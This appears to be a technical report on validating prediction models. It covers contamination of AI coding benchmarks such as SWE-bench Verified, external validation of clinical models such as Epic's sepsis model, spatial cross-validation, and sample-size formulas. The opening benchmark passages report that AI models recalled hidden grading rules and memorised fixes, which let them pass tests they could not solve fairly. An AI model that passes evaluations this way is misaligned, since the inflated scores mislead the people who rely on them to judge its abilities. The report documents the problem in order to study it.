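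Knowledge of hidden grading rules is more specific evidence. On nine of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden checks, while its predecessor did so on one. For example, when researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions for harmonising a tune, it gave the exact ranges for four voices that the hidden test used. A model might guess some of these rules from convention, and an automatic judge made the counts, so the increase is more convincing than any single case.

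### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from 12 public Python projects. A model must fix each bug without seeing the tests that will check its code. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the set.

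The first was faulty tasks. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model had often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests required a particular function name or extra features that the bug report didn't mention. If a model couldn't pass those 82 problems fairly, its highest possible fair score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for genuine progress.

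The second was contamination. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the bug report for at least some tasks. The questioning model was given the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the material, but it didn't measure how many points this added to their scores.

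Unfair tests lower scores, while contamination raises them. Contamination can also help a model pass an unfair test, because a model that remembers the original fix may know the function name that the test requires. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the hidden test required but the bug report didn't explicitly ask for. Epoch AI, an independent research group, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

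OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, which seemed less contaminated. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that incomplete fixes could pass.

### Can better tests prevent contamination?

Even a new test may contain material that was in a model's training data. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that at least 38% reused material from earlier benchmarks, human exams or similar sources.

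*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing tests in a form that models can answer but can't learn from. The text of each question would be replaced with the internal numbers that a language model calculates while processing it. The model needs only these numbers to answer, but ordinary training requires the text. Other models would need the numbers translated into their own internal format, and translation errors could change their scores.

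Recovering the text may also be too easy. The proposed release includes numbers from the model's first layer, which in a standard design depend only on each token and its position. Anyone with a copy of the model could calculate these numbers for every token in its vocabulary and recover the question by matching them to the released ones. A workable version would have to hide or alter that layer, and the later layers might also reveal the text.

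Some researchers try to suppress memorised answers while a contaminated model is generating its responses. They usually judge success by whether the model's average score returns to that of a clean model. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) show in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* that this can be misleading. If the success rate is 20 points too high on half the questions and 20 points too low on the other half, the averages match even though the rate is wrong on every question. The paper therefore compares the two models question by question. This requires a clean version of the same model, which an outside evaluator will rarely have.

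Private tests are the most direct protection. OpenAI now favours unpublished tests that experts write for the purpose, despite the cost. But Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that secrecy makes independent checks harder, and the two SWE-bench audits show how much those checks can find. Running a private test on a developer's servers also means sending the developer the questions. If developers see their scores, they can still adapt to the test, although the Kaggle results suggest that this does little harm when the test is large.

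Refreshed tests, which regularly replace old questions with new ones, allow public checking but need constant work, and each new set can leak after its release. Scores from different editions are hard to compare because a small change in how people choose the questions can shift accuracy by ten points or more. Testing older models on each new edition would help. If every model's score falls by about as much as harder questions would explain, the new edition is probably just harder. If one model's score falls much further than the rest, contamination is a likely reason.

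## Does a validated figure hold in other places and at later times?

A validated figure holds elsewhere only if the new cases resemble the old ones, and nobody can check that from the original data alone. Cross-validation, the bootstrap and a random test set all take their test cases from the original sample, so they estimate performance on more cases of the same kind. Clinical researchers call these methods internal validation. External validation tests a finished model on data from another place, period or group. In the studies below, accuracy on new data sometimes dropped to near chance, sometimes stayed the same and once rose.

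### Where a drop comes from

Suppose a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate has an apparent AUC of 0.90, a cross-validated AUC of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.78 at a new hospital. The drop from 0.90 to 0.84 is optimism. The drop from 0.84 to 0.78 has three possible causes besides chance:

- A changed mix of cases. The new hospital treats different kinds of patients, but patients with the same inputs still have the same risk.
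- A changed relation between inputs and outcome. Patients with the same inputs now have a different risk, perhaps because treatment has improved.
- Changed measurement. The new hospital records an input or defines the outcome differently.

With some extra work, an analyst can estimate how much each one matters. Giving more weight to those original patients who resemble the new hospital's shows the effect of the mix. Coding the new hospital's outcomes by the original definition shows the effect of measurement. The results might look like this:

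| Test | AUC | Drop | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients, as used for fitting | 0.90 | | |
| Cross-validation | 0.84 | 0.06 | Optimism |
| Cross-validation, reweighted to the new mix | 0.82 | 0.02 | Mix of cases |
| New hospital, original outcome definition | 0.79 | 0.03 | Relation |
| New hospital, its own definition | 0.78 | 0.01 | Measurement |

The sizes of the parts can depend on the order of the steps. Patil and colleagues used Shapley values, which average over all possible orders, to split their new-case degrees of freedom into bias, variance and a changed mix of inputs. Chance is a bigger problem in practice. If 100 of 1,000 patients at the new hospital deteriorate, the AUC of 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.03, so dividing up a drop of 0.06 is mostly guesswork.

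A different mix of patients can lower the AUC even if every predicted risk is exactly right. Suppose a model correctly assigns each patient a risk of 5%, 20% or 60%. At a hospital with equal numbers of patients at each risk, its AUC is 0.80. At a hospital where 80% of patients have the 20% risk and 10% have each of the other two, its AUC is 0.64, because most patients there have the same risk.

A change in the relation between predictors and outcome can make the predictions wrong while barely changing the AUC. Collins and colleagues give the example of surgical techniques that improve over time, so that more patients survive. If better surgery halves everyone's odds of dying, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has a true risk of 11%, but the ranking of the patients stays the same. External validation therefore has to check calibration as well as the AUC.

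### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals use a model from the software company Epic Systems to predict it. For the first version, Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, with sepsis in 7% of the stays, and found an AUC of 0.63.

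Some of that gap comes from how sepsis was defined. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise. The mix of patients mattered too. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

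Epic released a second version in 2022, built from decision trees and adjusted to each hospital's past data before use. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, using the scores it produced in live use. They set each alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

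| Health system | AUC | Threshold (0 to 100) | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Share of sepsis starting in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 39% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 72% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60% |

The new version beat the old one at all four, where the old one's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Some of that lead may come from the choice of outcome. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trained the new version on the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which Wong and colleagues also used to test both versions.

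On average, the AUCs are fairly close to Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86, but a hospital can't rely on the average. Michigan had to set its threshold at 14 to catch as many cases as Emory did at 37, so it would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold. Wong and colleagues suspect that sepsis is easier to predict when patients arrive with it than when they develop it during a complicated stay. The table is roughly consistent with this, though four health systems are too few to separate this effect from other differences between them.

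One of those differences is which patients count as test cases. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. That removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan but only 10% at Emory. The AUC also depends on whether whole visits or single predictions are scored. Wong and colleagues found a range of 0.82–0.92 when they scored whole visits, but 0.75–0.86 when they scored every prediction on whether sepsis followed within four hours.

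### Different patients or too many inputs?

In the sepsis example, the drop appeared after the developer had released the model. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) measured every stage of such a drop with the same data in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*. They used five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with 1,513 patients, and predicted from 217 inputs which patients would be in remission after four weeks. The model was an elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom the model classifies correctly), so random guessing would score about 0.5.

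| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients used for fitting | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within the trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Another trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Four trials pooled, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Two thirds of the total drop, 0.12 out of 0.18, had already appeared in cross-validation, so that part was optimism. To explain the rest, Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients differed too much between trials, that the trials didn't collect the right data, or that outcomes depend on details of each trial.

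Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, offer the simpler explanation that 217 inputs were too many for so few patients. They pooled 18 trials and drew training and test patients at random from the pool, in the same numbers as in the pooled analysis above, so differences between trials couldn't explain a poor score. With 33 inputs, the elastic net had a balanced accuracy of 0.58. Adding 184 inputs of pure noise lowered it to 0.54, the same as in the earlier study. A random forest's balanced accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.53 with 104 noise inputs.

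They also combined five methods into an ensemble that used only the 33 inputs. It scored 0.63 on held-out patients from the 18 trials and 0.68 on three trials not used for fitting or tuning. When they left out one trial at a time, the ensemble's score on the omitted trial was within the range expected for randomly drawn patients for 16 of the 18 trials.

This makes large differences between trials look unlikely, but having too many inputs can't easily explain everything. It should also have lowered the scores of the models that Chekroud and colleagues cross-validated within single trials. Those models were fitted to even fewer patients and still scored 0.60. That score may itself be a little too high, because the researchers used the same cross-validation to choose the penalties from 400 combinations. If so, optimism accounts for even more of the total drop.

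Other psychiatric models have been about as accurate in new data. In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, models of remission had a balanced accuracy of 62% to 69% within two groups of people with psychosis, and 64% to 66% when each was tested on the other group. *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care* used data on 6,452 patients from three Dutch organisations. The AUC was between 0.77 and 0.80 whether the researchers tested a model at its own organisation or at the others.

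### Why random splits mislead when cases are related

Even within a single data set, a random split can overstate how accurate a model will be at distant places, because it can put neighbouring places in both the training and test data. Suppose the outcomes at two neighbouring places have a correlation of ρ, and each has a mean of μ and a variance of σ². If one outcome is y′, the best linear prediction of the other is μ + ρ(y′ − μ). Its expected squared error is σ²(1 − ρ²), so R², the share of the variance that the predictions explain, is ρ². With a correlation of 0.73, R² is 0.53, even if the model contains no information about what causes the outcome. For a place so distant that the correlation is zero, R² is also zero.

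Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, found much the same pattern in forests. They combined measurements of 11.8 million trees in central Africa into about 60,000 one-kilometre squares. A random forest predicted the biomass (the weight of living trees per hectare) in each square from satellite images, climate and terrain. Ordinary ten-fold cross-validation gave an R² of 0.53. When they divided the squares into 44 regional clusters and held out one cluster at a time, R² was 0.14.

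They then tested single squares after removing all training data within a chosen radius of each. R² was 0.50 with no radius, about 0.15 at 50 kilometres and nearly zero beyond 100 kilometres. A random forest that used only each square's coordinates did about as well at every distance. This is strong evidence that the satellite and climate data mainly indicated each square's location, which helped only if the model had training data from nearby.

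Medical records have the same problem when one person appears several times. A flexible model can learn to recognise a patient from a few stable inputs and repeat the outcome it saw for that patient in training. Roberts, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2017) warn that ecologists regularly ignore such structure in their data when they cross-validate, and seriously underestimate the error as a result. There are several ways to split the data that keep related cases together:

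- By person. All of a person's records go into the same fold, which imitates predictions for people the model hasn't seen.
- By site. Whole hospitals, schools or companies go into the same fold, which imitates use at a new one.
- Forward in time. The analyst fits the model to earlier cases and tests it on later ones, as Coley and colleagues did for suicide risk and Roth did for data sets with timestamps.
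- By spatial block. All cases from one area go into the same fold, which imitates predictions for an area with no data.

Collins and colleagues object to splitting the data once by time when developing a model. A model fitted to the older data reflects outdated care, while testing on the older data shows only how well the model would have worked in the past. One alternative they describe is to estimate the effects of the inputs from all years and the baseline risk from only the most recent ones.

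### The dispute over spatial blocks

Spatial blocks can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021), Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues replied to Ploton and colleagues with a simulation. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, sampled 500 squares from it, fitted a random forest and compared its predictions with the whole map to get the true error. They did this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the squares.

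Ordinary cross-validation was almost unbiased when the sample was spread evenly or at random over the area, but too optimistic when the sample was clustered. Both spatial methods that Ploton and colleagues had used overstated the error, and removing all training data within a radius of each test point, here 350 kilometres, overstated it severely in every case. These methods overstate the error because they test the model only at places far from the training data, while most of a well-sampled map lies close to some of it.

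Wadoux and colleagues conclude that spatial cross-validation has no theoretical basis as a way to judge maps. They recommend drawing a new test sample from the mapped area, with a known chance of selection for every location. This gives an unbiased estimate of the map's accuracy even when neighbouring places are very similar and test points lie next to training points. But it requires new fieldwork, which researchers often can't afford.

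The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The African forest plots were in dense clusters with large gaps between them, and Wadoux and colleagues also found ordinary cross-validation too optimistic for clustered data. So the R² of 0.53 was probably too high for a map of the whole region, and the 0.14 may have been too low.

A general rule follows from writing the error as a function of distance. Let e(d) be the expected loss on a case at distance d from the nearest training case. If a share u(d) of the cases in actual use lie at that distance, and a share v(d) of the cases in the validation, then

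error in use = Σ u(d)e(d), and validation estimate = Σ v(d)e(d).

However error changes with distance from the training data, the validated error will match the error in use if the test cases are at the same distances as the cases the model will be used on. The split between training and test data should therefore imitate the intended use. Distance can mean kilometres, months since the last training data, or whether the training data include the same person or hospital. For example, splitting by person would be too strict for a glucose monitor that learns from its wearer's past readings and predicts the next one.

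The forest study's figures can be used to illustrate the size of the effect. The model's typical error was 56.5 tonnes per hectare in ordinary cross-validation and about 82 at more than 100 kilometres from the training data, where it did no better than predicting the average. Suppose a quarter of a map is as close to the training data as the test squares in ordinary cross-validation were, and the rest is more than 100 kilometres away. The typical error over the whole map would then be √(0.25 × 56.5² + 0.75 × 82²), or about 76. Ordinary cross-validation would underestimate it at about 57, and a test on distant squares alone would overestimate it at about 82.

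Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, turn this rule into a method by choosing folds so that the distances from held-out points to training points match the distances from the map's locations to the sample. The resulting folds are close to a random split when the sample is evenly spread, and closer to spatial blocks when it has large gaps.

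They repeated the Amazon simulation with two more kinds of sample, one that missed some areas and one taken entirely from outside the mapped region. The matched folds gave reliable estimates for every kind of sample except the one from outside. For that sample, every form of cross-validation, including spatial blocks, was too optimistic because the mapped region had conditions that no fold contained. Linnenbrink and colleagues advise against reporting one accuracy figure for such areas. They would limit both the predictions and the accuracy claim to places whose inputs resemble those in the cross-validation.

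### Leaving out one site at a time

When data come from several hospitals, regions or studies, internal-external cross-validation tests a model at sites whose data were not used to fit it, while the final model is still fitted to all the data. It is K-fold cross-validation with each site as one fold. As Collins and colleagues describe it, the analyst measures calibration and ranking separately at each left-out site, compares the results between sites and, if useful, averages them.

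Researchers used this method for the ISARIC 4C model, which predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. Their data covered 74,944 patients from nine regions of the United Kingdom. The AUC in the region left out was always between 0.75 and 0.77, which is good evidence that the model ranks patients about equally well across the country. These results don't show how well it would rank patients in other countries or patients with later variants of the virus.

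The spread between sites is at least as useful as the average, because it indicates how far a new hospital's result could be from that average. The new sepsis model's AUCs in four health systems average 0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.046. If we treat the four AUCs as a random sample from a normal distribution, the 95% range for a fifth system's AUC is 0.87 ± 3.18 × 0.046 × √(1 + 1/4), or 0.71 to the maximum possible value of 1. The range is this wide even though each system's AUC has a margin of error of only about 0.01.

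A single external validation gives no estimate of this spread. Someone who had tested the new sepsis model at only one hospital would have expected an AUC elsewhere of 0.92 if that hospital was MetroHealth, or 0.82 if it was Michigan. For the old version, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists external AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined results on 922,754 cases into an average AUC of 0.65, with an interval of 0.61 to 0.70. But it attributed 99.7% of the variation between the results to real differences rather than chance, so the AUC at another hospital could fall well outside that interval, which covers only the average.

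What a good result shows also depends on how similar the new site is to the original. Efthimiou and colleagues call a model reproducible if it performs as expected in a new sample from the same population, and transportable if it does so in a different but related population. A good result at a similar hospital nearby supports only reproducibility. Collins and colleagues also suspect that mostly favourable external validations get published, so published results are probably better than typical ones.

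### Monitoring after deployment

A model that works at a hospital today can become less accurate as patients, treatments and recording practices change. Regular checks after deployment can detect this, and they test the model on the cases the hospital cares about.

These checks are slow when the outcome is rare. With 100 expected events, the observed number typically varies by about ten through chance. A 20% rise in the true risk would add about 20 events, only twice that variation. A hospital with ten events a month would need about ten months of data to detect that rise.

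A model in use can also change the outcomes that a hospital uses to judge it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without early treatment, and that treatment prevents 20 of the 40 deteriorations. The records will show only 20 deteriorations, so the predicted risks will look twice as high as they should be. If the hospital then halved the predicted risks to match the records, staff might stop giving early treatment to patients who would benefit from it.

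The bias can also make a model look more accurate than it is. An alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which the Sepsis-3 definition uses to identify infections, so the alert helps to create the diagnosis it predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the new sepsis model's accuracy. It could have favoured the new version over the old one, because the new version was sending alerts during the study while the old one ran silently in the background.

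They found that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that the effect was small. The cleanest test would have been to run both versions silently, with no alerts to influence anyone, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital introducing its first such model can still test it silently by recording its predictions for some months before showing them to staff.

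## Which validation design suits which data set?

The bootstrap and repeated cross-validation suit a regression model with a few hundred cases, because they use every case for both fitting and testing. With plenty of data and a flexible model, one held-out test set is usually enough. If the data come from several hospitals, leaving out one hospital at a time is better. Whether there is plenty of data depends more on the number of cases with the outcome and the flexibility of the model than on the total number of records.

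### Head-to-head comparisons

Steyerberg, Harrell and colleagues (2001) compared the methods in *Internal validation of predictive models*, using data on 40,830 heart attack patients from the GUSTO-I trial, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days. They drew samples of 572 to 9,165 patients (5 to 80 events per variable), fitted a logistic regression with eight predictors to each, and checked the estimates on the remaining patients. Single splits underestimated the models' performance and gave widely varying results. Cross-validation with a tenth of the sample held out had little bias or variability, but it didn't suit every performance measure. The researchers recommended the bootstrap, which gave stable estimates with little bias.

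Austin and Steyerberg (2017), in *Events per variable (EPV) and the relative performance of different strategies*, measured how much splitting a sample worsens the estimate of a model's accuracy. They used 16,237 heart failure patients and ten predictors of death within a year, with 1,000 samples of each size. With ten events per variable, or about 310 patients, the apparent AUC averaged 0.763 and the true AUC 0.725. The bootstrap-corrected estimate was within about 0.004 of the true AUC. Splitting the sample into halves underestimated the AUC by 0.034 with five events per variable and by 0.009 with 20. A half split had about the same bias and variability as bootstrap correction would have had with half the patients.

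The split even had a larger mean squared error than the uncorrected apparent AUC. This is a weak reason to report apparent performance, which was too high on average at every sample size. Part of the split's error arose because its estimate came from a model fitted to half the patients but was compared with the performance of a model fitted to all of them.

Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014), in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, looked at samples with only about five events per variable. They made 50 data sets of about 82 pregnancies to predict Down syndrome from three predictors, and 150 data sets of about 128 births to predict emergency caesareans from five. They tested each model on all the other small data sets combined. For caesareans, the apparent AUC averaged 0.741 and the true AUC 0.681. The bootstrap, ten-fold cross-validation repeated 20 times and leave-pair-out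 cross-validation were all roughly unbiased, with similar errors. The error of a single split was larger than the bootstrap's by a median of 0.012 for caesareans and 0.022 for Down syndrome.

They also analysed one of the caesarean data sets 50 times with each of three methods, changing only the random numbers:

| Method | Models fitted per analysis | Standard deviation of the AUC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
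| Ten-fold cross-validation, once | 10 | 0.042 | 0.594–0.773 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation, 20 times | 200 | 0.009 | 0.669–0.707 |
| Bootstrap correction | 200 | 0.004 | 0.686–0.700 |

A single run of ten-fold cross-validation on the same 128 births could have made the model look nearly useless or fairly good. This noise shrinks with the square root of the number of repeats, so cross-validation would need about 100 repeats to be as steady as the bootstrap was here. Harrell (2017) gives the same number in *Split-Sample Model Validation*. Further repeats gain little once the noise is much smaller than the uncertainty from having so few patients.

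Leave-one-out cross-validation underestimated the AUC in both groups because Smith and colleagues pooled predictions from slightly different models before ranking the patients. For example, a model with no predictors gives each omitted patient the event rate among the other patients. That rate is slightly lower when the omitted patient had the event, so every patient with the event ranks below every patient without it, and the AUC is 0 instead of 0.5.

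In larger simulations by Smith and colleagues, the three better methods gave similar results with at least ten events per variable, except that the bootstrap overestimated the accuracy of a very weak model. With five or fewer events per variable, the bootstrap tended to overestimate the AUC, while cross-validation tended to underestimate it by a smaller amount. But with two events per variable, the bootstrap had the smaller mean squared error. For showing that a model is good enough to use, cross-validation is probably the better choice in such small samples, because it is less likely to overestimate the model's accuracy.

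### Flexible models and computing time

All of these comparisons used logistic regression with predictors chosen in advance. Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, asked how many events per variable each kind of model needs for the optimism in its AUC to fall below 0.01. They copied the records of three groups of patients 6 to 20 times and drew new outcomes from known models. For patients with brain injuries, logistic regression needed 18 to 23 events per variable. A random forest needed 163 when another forest had generated the outcomes, but its optimism never fell below 0.01 when other models had generated them.

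The forests predicted new outcomes about as well as logistic regression, but their apparent performance was misleading even in large samples. The problem may be larger than the study found, because copies of the same patient could be in both the development and the validation data.

Flexible models also take longer to validate, since each resample must repeat the tuning. Suppose, as in the earlier example of nested cross-validation, that tuning and fitting one model takes 101 fits. If each fit takes a minute on one machine, validation takes this long:

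| Design | Fits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Single split | 101 | 1.7 hours |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 1,010 | 17 hours |
| Ten-fold cross-validation, 20 times | 20,200 | 14 days |
| Bootstrap correction, 500 samples | 50,500 | 35 days |

For a logistic regression that takes a hundredth of a second to fit, even the last row would take less than ten minutes.

Rare outcomes make a single split less attractive. Results from the suicide-risk forest suggest that they can also make bootstrap correction unreliable for a flexible model, in which case cross-validation is safer.

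### The dispute over splitting

Most clinical statisticians want to abolish random splits. *Validation in prediction research* (Steyerberg, 2018) describes a leukaemia study that fitted a model to 44 patients and tested it on ten. Three of the ten relapsed, and the model separated them perfectly from the other seven. In simulations of such a test, a model with a true AUC of 0.7 achieved perfect separation 6% of the time, and 95% of its measured AUCs fell between 0.29 and 1. Steyerberg calls validation with three events "window-dressing". Yet splitting remains popular, and the 2020 review *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* found that 11 of the 16 articles that internally validated a new score used a split.

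Harrell considers splits unstable below about 20,000 subjects, because another split could give a noticeably different result. When the analyst also selects variables, a split tests only one of the many models that the selection could have produced, whereas resampling shows how much the selection varies. Steyerberg argues that large data sets don't need a split, because optimism is negligible with more than 100,000 events and fewer than 100 predictors. He argues that researchers should use such data to study how performance differs between settings.

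The three-way split is standard in machine learning. It saves work because the analyst tunes and fits the model only once. The score also applies to the exact model that people will use, including any decisions a program can't repeat. Austin and Steyerberg cite an example of such a decision from Picard and Berk, in which an analyst limits a variable's range after looking at a graph.

Supporters and critics of data splitting mostly have different data sets in mind. The evidence against splitting small samples is strong, even when the model is a tuned neural network. But a flexible model still needs validation when the data set is large, as the random forests above show. Collins and colleagues accept a split when a model takes too long to refit or when data-sharing rules keep databases apart. Harrell grants that splitting has one advantage when another researcher holds the test data and can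 guarantee that the developers never saw them.

Wang, Dou and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *Beyond AUC*. They describe the three-way split as typical but advise cancer researchers to add resampling and, if possible, a test on independent data.

### Choosing a sample size before fitting

Validation measures optimism after a model is fitted, but researchers can also limit it in advance by collecting enough data or estimating fewer coefficients. In *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019) derive a formula for the sample size from the shrinkage factor described in the section on regularisation.

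The factor is S = 1 − p/LR, where p is the number of candidate parameters (the earlier Q) and LR is the same likelihood measure as before. The Cox-Snell R² extends the share of variance explained to models such as logistic regression:

apparent R² = 1 − exp(−LR/n), so LR = −n ln(1 − apparent R²).

The apparent R² is too high because of overfitting. If R² is the value expected on new patients, the apparent value will be about R²/S. Substituting this into the shrinkage factor and solving for n gives

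n = p/((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S)).

For 20 parameters, a target shrinkage of 0.9 and an expected R² of 0.1, the logarithm is −0.118 and the required sample size n is 1,698. The count p must include every parameter the researchers consider, even those they later drop, and a categorical predictor with three levels counts as two parameters.

Riley and colleagues add two more criteria. The apparent and adjusted values of Nagelkerke's R², which is the Cox-Snell R² divided by its maximum possible value, should differ by at most 0.05. The sample should also be large enough to estimate the overall risk precisely. Each of the three criteria gives a sample size, and the study needs at least the largest of them. In an example from *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, a 2023 review, a model has 19 parameters, an expected R² of 0.356 and an outcome in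 18.5% of patients. The three criteria give 378, 488 and 232 patients, so the study needs at least 488.

This approach replaces the old rule of ten events per variable. A sample of 1,698 contains 8.5 events per parameter if 10% of patients have the outcome, and 25.5 if 30% do. However, researchers must guess R², usually from earlier studies, before they have any data of their own. If the true value in the first example were 0.05 instead of 0.1, they would need about 3,500 patients. As the section on regularisation explained, the formula can also give too small a sample for models that rank patients very well.

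The formula doesn't extend directly to flexible methods, because a forest or a set of boosted trees has no fixed number of parameters to use as p. Efthimiou and colleagues treat the result as a minimum for standard statistical models and say that machine learning needs several times more. Van der Ploeg and colleagues say it may need more than ten times as many events per variable as standard models.

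Researchers sometimes apply the formula to machine learning anyway. *Development and internal–external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a 2026 study of coronary artery disease, counted 32 candidate parameters and calculated a minimum of 1,756 participants. It had 2,067, only 18% more. A learning curve is a better check for such models. The analyst fits the model to increasingly large parts of the data and scores each fit on held-out cases. If the score is still rising at the full sample size, more data would probably help.

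Many studies do no useful sample size calculation. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology*, a 2022 review, found that studies used a median of 647 patients and 195 events to develop a model. Five studies justified their sample size, and the reviewers considered all five justifications flawed.

### 400 patients and a logistic regression

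Suppose 80 of 400 patients have the outcome and earlier studies suggest an R² of 0.15. The sample size is fixed, so the researchers solve the formula for p instead:

p = 400 × (0.9 − 1) × ln(1 − 0.15/0.9) = 7.3.

The data can support a model with seven parameters, which the researchers should choose from earlier research without checking which ones predict the outcome in these data. A 70/30 split would leave about 24 events for testing. If the true AUC were 0.80, the standard error of its estimate would be about 0.05, so the test could hardly distinguish a mediocre model from a very good one.

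The researchers therefore fit the model to all 400 patients and use Harrell's correction with at least 500 bootstrap samples. In every sample they repeat each step that affects the model, including filling in missing values, any selection of variables and any tuning. Efthimiou and colleagues prefer drawing the bootstrap sample before filling in the missing values, though the reverse order takes less computing. Because all 400 patients help to fit the final model, none are left for a separate test. The researchers should settle on the predictors and the analysis plan before they look at the outcomes.

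The corrected AUC and calibration slope are reported with intervals from the nested error bootstrap, because those intervals apply to the performance of the fitted model. With 500 outer samples and 200 inner samples for each, this takes about 100,000 fits, or about 17 minutes if each takes 0.01 seconds.

If the corrected slope is below 1, analysts can also use it to shrink the coefficients. Riley and colleagues describe a similar model for 394 patients with diabetes who were starting dialysis, 84 of whom died within a year. The bootstrap gave a shrinkage factor of 0.903, which reduced the coefficient for smoking from 0.631 to 0.570. Dividing both ends of the slope's interval by the same factor gives the interval for the shrunken model's slope.

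### 50,000 records and boosted trees

Suppose 5% of 50,000 records have the outcome. The researchers set aside 10,000 records at random as a test set, keeping all of a person's records in the same set. The test set contains about 500 records with the outcome, and the researchers don't look at it until the model is final.

They compare 40 settings by five-fold cross-validation on the other 40,000 records, which takes 200 fits, and then fit the best setting to all 40,000. In every fold they repeat any step that uses the outcomes, such as choosing inputs or replacing categories with average outcomes. If they use early stopping, they choose the stopping point with part of the training data, not with the fold to be scored. They use the cross-validation scores only to choose the setting.

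They then score the final model once on the 10,000 test records. In Steyerberg's simulations with 500 events and a true AUC of 0.80, 95% of the measured AUCs fell between 0.78 and 0.82. The researchers can calculate such an interval by resampling people from the test set, without refitting the model. They should also compare the observed number of events with the predicted number. Chance could move the observed number up or down by about 9%, so the test can't detect a smaller error in the overall risk.

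The simplest option after that is to use the tested model without refitting it, so that the score and interval still apply.

If only 0.5% of the records had the outcome, this plan would be much weaker, because the test set would contain only 50 events and the margin of error for an AUC of 0.80 would be about 0.06. Nested cross-validation with five outer folds would use all 250 events for testing, but it would require 1,206 fits, including the final model. The usual confidence interval would probably be somewhat too narrow, which the researchers should mention.

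### Ten hospitals and one model

Internal-external cross-validation suits a data set from ten hospitals when the model is meant for new hospitals. It leaves out one hospital at a time, fits the model on the other nine, and tests it on the one left out. Mixing patients from all ten in every fold would instead measure accuracy for new patients at the same hospitals. Every round repeats all the modelling steps, and any tuning within a round also leaves out whole hospitals. Each hospital's data are kept out of the modelling only in the round that tests it, and the final model uses data from all ten.

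Suppose each hospital has 1,000 patients and 100 events, and the ten AUCs average 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.03. Each AUC has a standard error of about 0.023, so chance explains part of the spread. Subtracting the squared standard error from the variance and taking the square root gives a true standard deviation between hospitals of about 0.02. The 95% interval is 0.76 to 0.80 for the average AUC, but about 0.73 to 0.83 for an eleventh hospital. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the model needs the wider interval, but the researchers should report both, along with the AUC and calibration at each hospital.

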